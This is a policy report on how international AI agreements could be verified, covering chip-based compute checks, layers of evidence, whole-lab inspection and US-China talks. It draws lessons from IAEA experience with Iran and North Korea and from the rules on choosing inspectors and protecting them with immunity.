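# Verifying AI agreements when the inspected state can expel or prosecute investigators

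## What an AI agreement would need checked, and by whom

Verification lets each party to an international agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties use inspectors, seals, cameras and satellites for this. An agreement on artificial intelligence would need some equivalent, because a government that holds back its own AI companies falls behind any rival that only pretends to.

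Most of the checking would happen on the territory of the state under suspicion, the *host state*. The *verifier*, a foreign government or international body, would send inspectors there. The host state controls visas, police and courts, so it can refuse to let inspectors in, send them home or jail them, for example on a charge of spying. It has even more power over its own citizens, including the engineers inspectors would most like to talk to.

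No AI agreement in force provides for inspectors. Detailed proposals exist, and the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have been in official talks since 2026.

### Why the proposals start with chips

An AI model is a very large file. Its owner can copy it to another country without anyone noticing, and the data and algorithms behind it are just as easy to move. The machines that produce it are harder to move or hide, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in data centres. Researchers call the computing power these chips supply *compute* and usually measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the most powerful systems in 2024 had each taken about 10^25 FLOP to train (a one followed by 25 zeros).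 An agreement can set a compute threshold of this kind and forbid training runs above it, or require a licence for them.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, gives five reasons for making compute the target of regulation. Frontier AI requires it, and the amount used in training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Outsiders can detect it, since large clusters of chips take up buildings and electricity. Governments can withhold it, which is nearly impossible with an algorithm. Engineers can measure it. Its supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, manufacturing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board also notes a drawback of states being able to withhold compute. Some already do so through export controls, so any scheme for counting chips begins amid an existing dispute over who may have them.

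Some proposals cover more than compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. They make verification central because they assume that the parties do not trust each other. The research restrictions are much harder to check than the training limits, because a new training method can begin with a few people's idea and a modest number of experiments, neither of which is visible in satellite images.

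Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if a verifier established beyond doubt that a model took fewer than X operations to train, somebody would still have to show that models below X are safe enough.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, divide the task more finely than earlier writers. They consider only large-scale compute, which they define as thousands of AI chips in use for several months, so universities and small firms fall outside the scheme. The verifier has to show that the declared uses of this compute comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

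Suppose a host state reports a data centre with 20,000 chips. It says that the chips spent the spring training one model, and that the model then passed a test of whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. The verifier has four things to find out:

- whether that training run really produced that model, or whether the host state has handed over a tamer substitute;
- whether the test result is genuine and the model has the properties that the rules require;
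- whether the 20,000 chips did anything else in the same months;
- whether the host state has another data centre that it did not report, or many small clusters that together amount to one.

The first three questions concern a *declared site*, a facility that the host state has reported. The fourth concerns *undeclared sites*, so inspections of declared sites cannot answer it, however thorough they are. The verifier first has to establish how many chips the factories made, who bought them, and how many are where the host state says they are. This verified starting inventory is the *baseline*. An unbroken record of where the chips go afterwards gives the verifier *continuity of knowledge*, a term from nuclear inspection. If inspectors lose track of the chips for half a year, they must reconstruct the missing part of the record before they can again say that no chips are missing. The inventory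 also has to cover chips in other countries because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns, a developer can rent data-centre capacity abroad.

### Six layers of evidence

For these tasks, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. They drew on the literature and on 18 interviews with experts.

1. **Chip features.** Security functions inside the AI chip make it log traces of its own activity for confidential analysis.
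2. **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips, and the verifier compares it with what the host state declared.
3. **Analogue sensors.** Meters record physical quantities such as power use, which tell the verifier whether the declared work adds up to the total.
4. **Whistleblower programmes.** Employees get a channel, and an incentive, to report violations to the verifier.
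5. **Interviews.** The verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies between their accounts.
6. **National intelligence.** Spy agencies collect evidence through human sources, hacking and intercepted signals.

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses. They acknowledge that a determined state could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until there is substantial progress on many engineering problems, including how to make tamper-proof enclosures for servers and how to recognise code written to fool the checks. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

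So the layers that a verifier could use soonest are made of people, and people are what a host state can most easily remove.

Wasil and colleagues had earlier sorted ten methods by how much permission each needs. Five are *national technical means*, the arms-control term for a state's own ways of observing another from outside: remote sensing by satellite or aircraft, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. These need *access*, which means permission to enter a site, take measurements, see records or speak to staff. The last two are chip location tracking and automatic reports from chips when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose. Both depend on rules about how manufacturers design the hardware.

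A state can give inspectors partial access to a site. Under some arms-control treaties, a party can demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects. The host state may then insist on *managed access*, in which inspectors enter under agreed limits, such as covers over unrelated equipment or a ban on entering certain rooms.

Dividing verification methods by how much consent they need from the host state is useful, but the categories are less distinct than they appear. Wasil and colleagues count whistleblowers among the methods that need little or no consent. Legally, a verifier doesn't need a government's permission to receive a tip, but the person giving it still lives under that government. They concede that a determined government might physically or digitally stop employees from reaching the verifier, and suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a remedy, but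 these would again require access. Wasil and colleagues also expect that chips would have to keep activity logs for a data centre inspection to reveal a forbidden training run, as opposed to a forbidden building.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

A 2026 proposal uses almost no monitoring hardware. Its background is a July 2026 letter, described by the US think tank IFP, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Sceptics replied that the US could never be sure that China was slowing down too. Monitoring devices that protect trade secrets are not yet secure against a state that wants to defeat them, and states would not accept devices that leak those secrets.

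*Whole-lab inspection* is an answer to the sceptics. US and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They would walk through the offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are running. The companies already collect most of this for their own purposes, so setting up the system would mostly mean giving inspectors access. Inspectors could use AI systems to search the records, then follow up on anything flagged. They would see about as much as a company's own head of information security, but would have no power to run anything.

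The proposal's supporters argue that this view would let inspectors enforce rules much finer than a FLOP limit. Inspectors could restrict the use of AI to design its own successors by looking at the jobs that use the most compute and asking what they are for. They could also limit how long AI agents work unattended, and allow post-training, in which a developer improves a trained model's particular skills, only in certain fields, such as medicine. To find hidden projects, the two governments would require the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records, compare the totals with the compute at the declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution.

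The supporters mainly claim that none of this requires new technology. They cite nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. They also say AI companies already leak so many trade secrets through staff turnover, bribery and hacking that resident inspectors would expose few more.

They also consider the case in which a government refuses inspection or later revokes it. They reply that the other side could still slow that government's AI programme from outside, through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers in the chip industry, or covert cyberattacks that corrupt training runs. The threat of such punishment gives a government a reason not to expel the inspectors, but it does not help the other side find out what is happening in the laboratories once they have gone.

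Wasil and colleagues allow for either national or international inspection teams. Whole-lab inspection uses nationals of the rival power. The host state will readily suspect them of spying, and their job would in fact be to read a strategic industry's internal communications. A neutral body might attract less suspicion, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that it is hard to find an auditor all sides trust. The Board treats this difficulty as an argument for building the checks into hardware.

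### How much of this researchers think feasible

The Board reports that experts disagree widely about the hardware. The most optimistic think a system that rival states could use on each other would cost tens of millions of dollars and could be produced at scale after two years, while the most pessimistic think such a system is impossible.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published by the Oxford Martin School, concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They could verify some with existing hardware, but others would need major investment in new infrastructure. Rules on AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years "if serious efforts are made", but nobody has yet made efforts on that scale.

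The most recent assessment is by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), and the Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* examines what past cooperation between the two countries can teach, and how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. It discusses three complementary approaches to checking, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers judge that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, more testing and more contact with public authorities and industry. They want the two countries to develop the mechanisms through research that both can trust, in preparation for more capable systems that may call for more ambitious measures. Their position is much more cautious than the case for whole-lab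 inspection, but compatible with it, because they address what governments might be brought to accept rather than what inspectors could do if governments let them in.

### Where diplomacy stands

Official talks on AI grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Beijing announced the talks as a formal outcome, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* calls this discrepancy telling. The first session took place in September, during the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

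Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

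The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he instead reported that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports those remarks and adds that the US Commerce Department had that same week tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called for more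 coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military pledge. Such a pledge would be hard to check by the methods above, because counting chips does not show who orders an attack.

As of late November 2026, the two governments had announced a dialogue, a channel for warnings and a shared principle, but no right for either side to enter a data centre, read a log or interview an engineer in the other's territory. IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, which suggests the work is at an early stage. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

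Governments have avoided intrusive verification before. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the negotiators of the 1963 test-ban treaty wanted to ban all nuclear tests but left out underground explosions, the one category that required intrusive verification. AI negotiators could likewise limit an agreement to what can be checked with satellites and customs records. To check more than that, they would have to send people, install equipment that people must maintain, or rely on employees who stay behind after inspectors leave. They would then need to know which of these methods still work when the host state removes or arrests the people who run them.

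## How a state withdraws access in stages

A host state can take away most of a verifier's access without expelling anyone. The best records of this come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and each signs a *safeguards agreement* with the agency. The country declares its nuclear sites and material. Inspectors check the declarations by counting, weighing and sealing containers, installing cameras, and wiping surfaces for specks of uranium, according to a Georgia Tech explainer.

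In order of increasing severity, a host state can delay access, refuse particular inspectors, close particular sites, suspend cooperation by law, and expel all inspectors. Iran has taken the first four steps since 2021, though not in that order, and North Korea has expelled inspectors twice.

### Delays, rejected inspectors and closed sites

Delay is the least risky way for a host state to withhold access, because it never has to refuse outright. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2023) describes an example (most of the agency's quarterly reports on Iran have the same title). In March 2023 Iran agreed to allow some extra monitoring and to supply information about places where inspectors had found unexplained uranium. By September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, was complaining that Iran seemed to have "frozen" the arrangement. Mohammad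 Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, expected no significant progress while sanctions remained. When the agency proposed two next steps, Iran called them "not acceptable" and offered no alternative.

A state can also reject individual inspectors the IAEA proposes, or withdraw its acceptance of them later. On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several specialists in uranium enrichment, the process that produces reactor fuel or, if continued for long enough, bomb material. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said the agency had lost about a third of its most experienced inspectors for the country. He condemned the decision but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permits it.

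Eslami said the rejected inspectors came from three European countries that had shown "harsh political behaviors". He also said that Iran had accepted 120 others, according to Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based abroad. That number does little to address the loss of the rejected inspectors, because an agency can have plenty of inspectors and still lack experts on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A joint statement published by the UK government criticized Iran for also denying visas to agency officials.

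Small mistakes by inspectors can give the host state a reason to bar them. In May 2025 two inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took pages describing the inside of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna, when they should have left them at the site. The agency returned the pages within two weeks and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran rejected both inspectors that August. By then Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow.

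Iran had started closing sites earlier, on 23 February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more places and information than the basic agreement does. Modified Code 3.1 obliges a state to hand over design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, while the older version normally lets it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Iran says the older version now applies, but the agency says Iran cannot change the rule on its own.

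Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants, but Iran shut them out of the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Since then, the agency has not known how many centrifuges Iran has, so it cannot rule out that Iran has installed some of them in a secret plant.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the suspension law

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-nation board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth, and agreed to let inspectors see it. They planned to visit on 13 June, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

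The agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued that September. This sequence matters to the later argument over blame. The inspectors left because of an attack by other states, not because Iran expelled them, though Iran then restricted their return.

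Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by law. Parliament passed the bill on 25 June 2025 by 221 votes to none, according to Iran International's *Iran moves to suspend cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* (2025), and the president signed it a week later. Iran Daily's *Iranian Parliament moves to suspend cooperation with IAEA* (2025) describes its terms. The law bars inspectors from entering, forbids new monitoring cameras and stops reports to the agency. These bans last until the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, confirms that the country's nuclear sites and scientists are safe and that others respect its right to enrich uranium. Anyone who breaks the law or fails to apply it faces six months to two years in prison, a fine, or 31 to 74 lashes.

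Those penalties fall on Iranians, so an official who isn't sure whether the council has approved a visit now has a strong personal reason to turn the inspectors away, even if the government would have let them in.

### Attempts to restore access

In August 2025, Iran proposed that the agency request visits to undamaged sites case by case. For the damaged sites, Iran would send a report within a month of a deal, and the two sides would then negotiate access. Grossi objected that the existing agreement already obliged Iran to admit inspectors after due notice. On 9 September, the two sides signed a compromise in Cairo. Grossi explained in World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* that it kept the agency's system of advance notice, but that Iran would follow its new internal procedures. Those procedures still gave the security council a say in access.

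Over the next two days the agency gave notice of eleven inspections at undamaged sites in Tehran and Isfahan. Iran allowed inspectors into only one of the facilities, a research reactor, according to the November edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). More visits followed after a letter of complaint, and on 11 November Iran pointed out that it had hosted eleven inspections since August. All were at the Bushehr nuclear power station or at research facilities in Tehran, and none was at an enrichment plant.

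On 20 November the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand full cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

Even then, Iran still allowed some access. In February 2026 it described a request to visit two more undamaged places as "currently under consideration", and inspectors visited both within two weeks. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, of which 13 escaped damage in June 2025. By 27 February inspectors had visited all 13 except a power station in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not entered any of the damaged facilities.

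The United States and Israel attacked again the next day, 28 February, two days after Grossi attended American-Iranian talks in Geneva. The agency again stopped all inspections. It returned to Bushehr at the start of June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), and again in September, but it has inspected nothing else in Iran since the war began. Bushehr's reactor runs on low-enriched uranium from Russia, so it is about the least worrying site in the country. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) dates the loss of access to other sites to June 2025, but the agency's own reports list visits between then and the February attack.

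In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions. In November Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack.

### Why inspectors cannot resume where they stopped

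The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the June 2025 attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. That is a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. Grossi has said the 60% material could be enough for as many as ten bombs, if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest partly from the plants' operating records. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 nobody from the agency had seen it for about a year and a half.

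Inspectors don't remeasure everything on each visit. If they weighed a cylinder in April and found its seal unbroken in May, they can rely on the April measurement. This continuity of knowledge depends on every check in the series. Once a seal is broken or a camera is gone, the old measurement shows only what the cylinder held on the day they weighed it.

If inspectors returned to Isfahan and found 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg might be under rubble, or an explosion might have scattered it. Iran might have moved it to another tunnel or fed it into a hidden plant. Weighing what is left would not show which of these had happened. Even if inspectors found exactly 440.9 kg, Iran could have produced more in the meantime with centrifuges that nobody has counted since 2021. Georgia Tech warns more generally that renewed access will not necessarily show what happened during the gap.

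Iran may have moved the uranium. On the first day of the June 2025 attacks, its foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. In early 2026, satellite images showed vehicles regularly passing the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

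The new Isfahan plant is a harder problem because inspectors have never seen it and have no earlier record to update. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is somewhere in the same tunnel complex. The rule that Iran dropped in 2021 would have required it to give the agency design information as soon as it decided to build the plant. The agency might then have had drawings and a location well before the bombing.

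Before the agency could rebuild a baseline, Iran would have to file a special report on the status of the damaged sites and the nuclear material that was there, along with updated descriptions of the buildings. The two sides would then agree how inspectors could enter safely. The inspectors would compare each building with its description, and count, weigh and sample whatever they found. Finally, they would compare the totals with the June 2025 estimate, and Iran would have to explain any difference.

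That last step can take a long time even when inspectors have access. In March 2022 they found a discrepancy in the amount of natural uranium at a conversion plant, and Iran accepted there was a shortfall. Twenty months later the two sides were still exchanging information about it. The discrepancy after June 2025 is likely to be far harder to explain, since it may involve bombed buildings, several kinds of material and a long period without records the agency trusts.

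The record had also been weakening for years before the strikes. The agency warned in 2021 that its confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined" (quoted by the International Crisis Group).

### The dispute over who is to blame

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four countries told the board in November 2026 that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out of the damaged sites, and that inspectors had long been ready to return. The agency holds that Iran cannot legally suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, or make cooperation depend on the end of what Grossi called "perceived threats".

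In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), replies that Iran has suspended nothing and cannot perform its obligations during a war. Najafi relies on two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover events that make performance impossible and fundamental changes of circumstances. Najafi also argues that the agency withdrew its own inspectors because Iran was unsafe, so it can hardly demand that Iran guarantee their safety. On this view, the attackers caused the loss of continuity of knowledge. In November, Najafi said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

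The claim that compliance was impossible is convincing for a bombed tunnel during an air war. It is much less convincing for September 2025, when the fighting had stopped and Iran still turned inspectors away from undamaged buildings. It is also hard to reconcile with a law whose stated purpose is to suspend cooperation. Some of the agency's requests don't require a visit to a damaged site. Iran could write its special report in an office, and the agency has offered to review the new plant's design at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran.

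Iran has a better argument against the paperwork than impossibility, which is that a complete declaration would list where the remaining uranium is. Iranian lawmakers already accuse the agency of helping Israel to attack by publishing what inspectors learned, and the government has asked for stricter confidentiality, citing an American reward for information on its nuclear programme. Cooperation did not prevent the February 2026 attack, which came during negotiations and after inspectors had returned to nearly all the undamaged sites. According to Najafi, American attacks resumed that summer, weeks after the two governments had signed a memorandum in Islamabad.

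None of this helps the agency find the uranium. Whoever is at fault, the strikes badly damaged the plants that inspectors could visit and left inspectors without their record of the material those plants had made.

### North Korea after the inspectors left

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the NPT. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor the shutdown of the Yongbyon reactor under a deal reached in six-country talks. In April 2009 North Korea expelled them again, and within a few years it had restarted activities related to uranium enrichment and plutonium production, the two routes to bomb material.

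Since then, according to Georgia Tech, other countries have had to rely on satellite images, seismic data, and airborne traces such as radioactive xenon. An underground nuclear test shakes seismographs around the world, and leaking xenon can help confirm that the explosion was nuclear. Satellites can photograph new buildings and activity around a reactor, but they cannot weigh plutonium or count centrifuges under a roof. Enrichment is especially hard to follow from outside. Outsiders now get their clearest evidence from a test, after North Korea has already built the device.

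### The same stages at an AI data centre

The table below applies the nuclear cases to the earlier example of a data centre with 20,000 chips. It is a projection, because no state has yet hosted inspectors under an AI agreement.

| Stage | What it could look like at the data centre | What the verifier loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | The operator postpones a visit for "maintenance" or hands over chip logs weeks late | Time in which a training run can finish or chips can leave |
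| Rejected inspectors | The host state refuses visas to the few people who can read training logs, but admits plenty of generalists | The ability to understand what inspectors are looking at |
| Closed sites | Inspectors can enter the main halls, but not the warehouses, repair shops or new buildings | A reliable count of chips, and with it the search for undeclared sites |
| Suspension by law | A new law punishes staff who share logs or admit inspectors without the approval of a security agency | The help of engineers who would otherwise cooperate |
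| Expulsion | All inspectors leave, and the host state controls any equipment they leave behind | Everything except what outsiders can observe or employees report |

A delay in access could do more damage to AI verification than to inspections of a uranium plant. A large training run lasts a few months, so a verifier that loses access for that long could miss a whole run. Nuclear work also leaves traces that are hard to clean up. In 2020 IAEA inspectors took samples at Varamin, an undeclared site in Iran, and found uranium particles consistent with work that the agency dates to 1999–2003, even though Iran had demolished most of the buildings in 2004. A chip probably keeps no comparable trace of an old computation once the logs are erased.

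Inspectors who regain access can recount chips more easily than they can find out how the chips were used. After six months away, they could check serial numbers and find, say, 19,000 of the original 20,000. The operator might say that the other 1,000 had failed and been scrapped, which is plausible, since chips do fail. Without trusted disposal records, the inspectors could not tell whether those chips had been scrapped or were running in another city. Even if all 20,000 were still in their racks, the count would not show how they had been used during those six months.

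In Iran, the earliest sign was a change in what the government had to report about new facilities, more than four years before the June 2025 strikes. The closest equivalent for AI would be a host state that stops giving notice of planned data centres, or stops letting inspectors follow chips through import and repair, while visits to the declared halls continue. Iran rejected inspectors who specialised in enrichment 21 months before the strikes, so a verifier should track its remaining inspectors' skills as well as their number. It should also track where visits take place, because in the autumn of 2025 Iran could truthfully cite eleven inspections while keeping the agency out of every enrichment plant.

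A change in who approves visits is another warning sign, though in Iran it came only after the bombing. When approval moves from a technical ministry to a security council, inspectors can no longer settle a problem with the people who run the site.

These signs can mislead, because states also reject inspectors for ordinary reasons. The two visits that Iran had "under consideration" in February 2026 did take place. The signs also could not have shown that a third country would attack. Supporters of whole-lab inspection count on the threat of sabotage and cyberattacks to deter expulsions. The attacks on Iran, though not a response to an expulsion, show that carrying out such a threat could force the remaining inspectors to leave for their own safety and give the host state an argument for not taking them back.

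A verifier that notices these signs can use the access it still has to count all the chips ahead of schedule, copy the logs it is entitled to and visit the sites it has been putting off. The IAEA has a firm figure for most of Iran's 60% uranium because its inspectors measured 432.9 kg of it before they left. They had no time to inspect the plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing.

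## Choosing treaty inspectors and protecting them from arrest

In 2023, Iran used a right in its safeguards agreement to reject the IAEA's enrichment specialists. The negotiators of an AI agreement would have to decide how much of that right to grant. They would first have to decide who employs the inspectors, because a host state may treat a rival's officials, an international organisation's officials and its own citizens differently from one another.

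### Inspectors from a rival state or an institution

States have arranged treaty inspections in three ways. They can inspect each other, which researchers call *party-on-party* inspection. They can create a new organisation under the treaty, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Or they can give the job to an existing organisation, as the NPT's members did with the IAEA.

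The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how close party-on-party inspection can get. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

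The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of arms control agreements that lists 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted them by type of inspector. The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties. In treaties with more members, they do so in 53% of the mechanisms, while bodies created by the treaty run 26% and outside organisations run 21%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the difference partly by the fact that two states can arrange mutual visits far more easily than a hundred can. They add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

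Access also varies with the type of inspector. Chennery and colleagues found that party-on-party mechanisms focus on examining particular items closely, while institutional inspectors get access to wider areas. Institutions also carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, though they run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms. An AI agreement would need both kinds of access, because inspectors would have to examine individual items to count the chips in a declared hall and search wider areas for chips that the host state had moved to a warehouse.

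These figures show what treaties permit, not what inspectors managed to do. Many of the two-party treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% figure partly reflects that one relationship.

That relationship did produce unusually thorough inspections. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification rules. The top three were American treaties with the Soviet Union or Russia: START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54). The researchers credit political symmetry, meaning that each side had the same reasons and power to demand strict checks of the other. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came fourth, with 49, although it relied on IAEA inspectors and gave Iran no right to inspect anybody in return. Symmetry helps, but a state under enough pressure will accept strict inspection without it.

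The track record also does not settle who should do the inspecting. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest version of either IAEA inspections or inspections by the two superpowers.

Researchers using the same database disagree about who should inspect AI laboratories. Chennery and colleagues would start with two-party oversight, in which governments inspect laboratories, and build an international inspectorate over the longer term. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think two-party exchanges will be insufficient and want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the precedents clearly support using inspectors from the rival state, as in whole-lab inspection. The case for an international institution would be stronger if other countries with large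 data centres joined.

### How a host state strikes names off the list

Before an institution can send inspectors, it must propose them by name, a step called *designation*, and the host state can object.

Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency must propose somebody else whenever a state objects to an inspector. The clause sets no limit on refusals, but if a state's repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's board "with a view to appropriate action".

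A state can use this right to punish inspectors for what they write. In 2010 Iran objected to two inspectors who had recently worked there, saying their reports were incorrect. The agency's head at the time, Yukiya Amano, expressed full confidence in them, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010). Other inspectors could reasonably conclude that they might lose their posting if they report an unwelcome finding.

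The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has tighter rules:

1. The OPCW sends each member state a list of proposed inspectors, with their nationalities and qualifications.
2. The state has 30 days to object in writing, with or without a reason. If it does nothing, the inspectors count as accepted.
3. Within the same 30 days it must issue them visas that allow repeated entry and last at least two years.
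4. It can still object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after another 30 days.
5. Once the OPCW has notified the state of an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from that team.

These rules prevent a host state from refusing inspectors by delaying its answer, or from removing the only person who can interpret the evidence once the team is on its way. The state can still remove that person from the list a few months earlier. If objections leave too few inspectors, the OPCW's director-general must refer the problem to its Executive Council, so the process again ends with a political body.

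### Immunity and expulsion

Once inspectors are in the country, they depend on immunity. Under diplomatic immunity, the host state may not arrest a diplomat at all, and its remedy for misconduct is to declare the diplomat *persona non grata*, or unwelcome, and send the person home. *Functional immunity* is narrower. It protects people from arrest and trial only for acts that belong to their official mission, which leaves room for dispute about which acts qualify.

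OPCW inspectors get most of a diplomat's protection while they are in the inspected country. The police may not arrest them, search their papers or enter their living quarters, and the inspectors may send coded messages to headquarters. After they leave, they keep immunity for their official acts. Only the director-general can waive this immunity.

Section 22 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations covers outside experts who carry out UN missions without joining its staff. It protects them from arrest and from seizure of their baggage, and makes their papers inviolable. It also gives them immunity from legal proceedings over what they say, write or do for the mission, and this immunity continues after the mission ends.

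The UN holds that states cannot declare its staff persona non grata. When Somalia did this to Nicholas Haysom, the head of the UN mission there, in January 2019, the UN replied that the doctrine applies only to diplomats whom one state accredits to another, but it announced in the same statement that it would appoint a new head of mission. It made the same objection in 2021, when Ethiopia ordered out seven UN officials whom it accused of meddling, as DW reported. The Somali case suggests that the argument offers little protection in practice, because the government got Haysom replaced even though the UN never conceded the point. An AI inspectorate could not use the argument if its own treaty let host states strike inspectors off the list.

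### Can experts claim immunity against their own country?

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, has given two opinions on this question.

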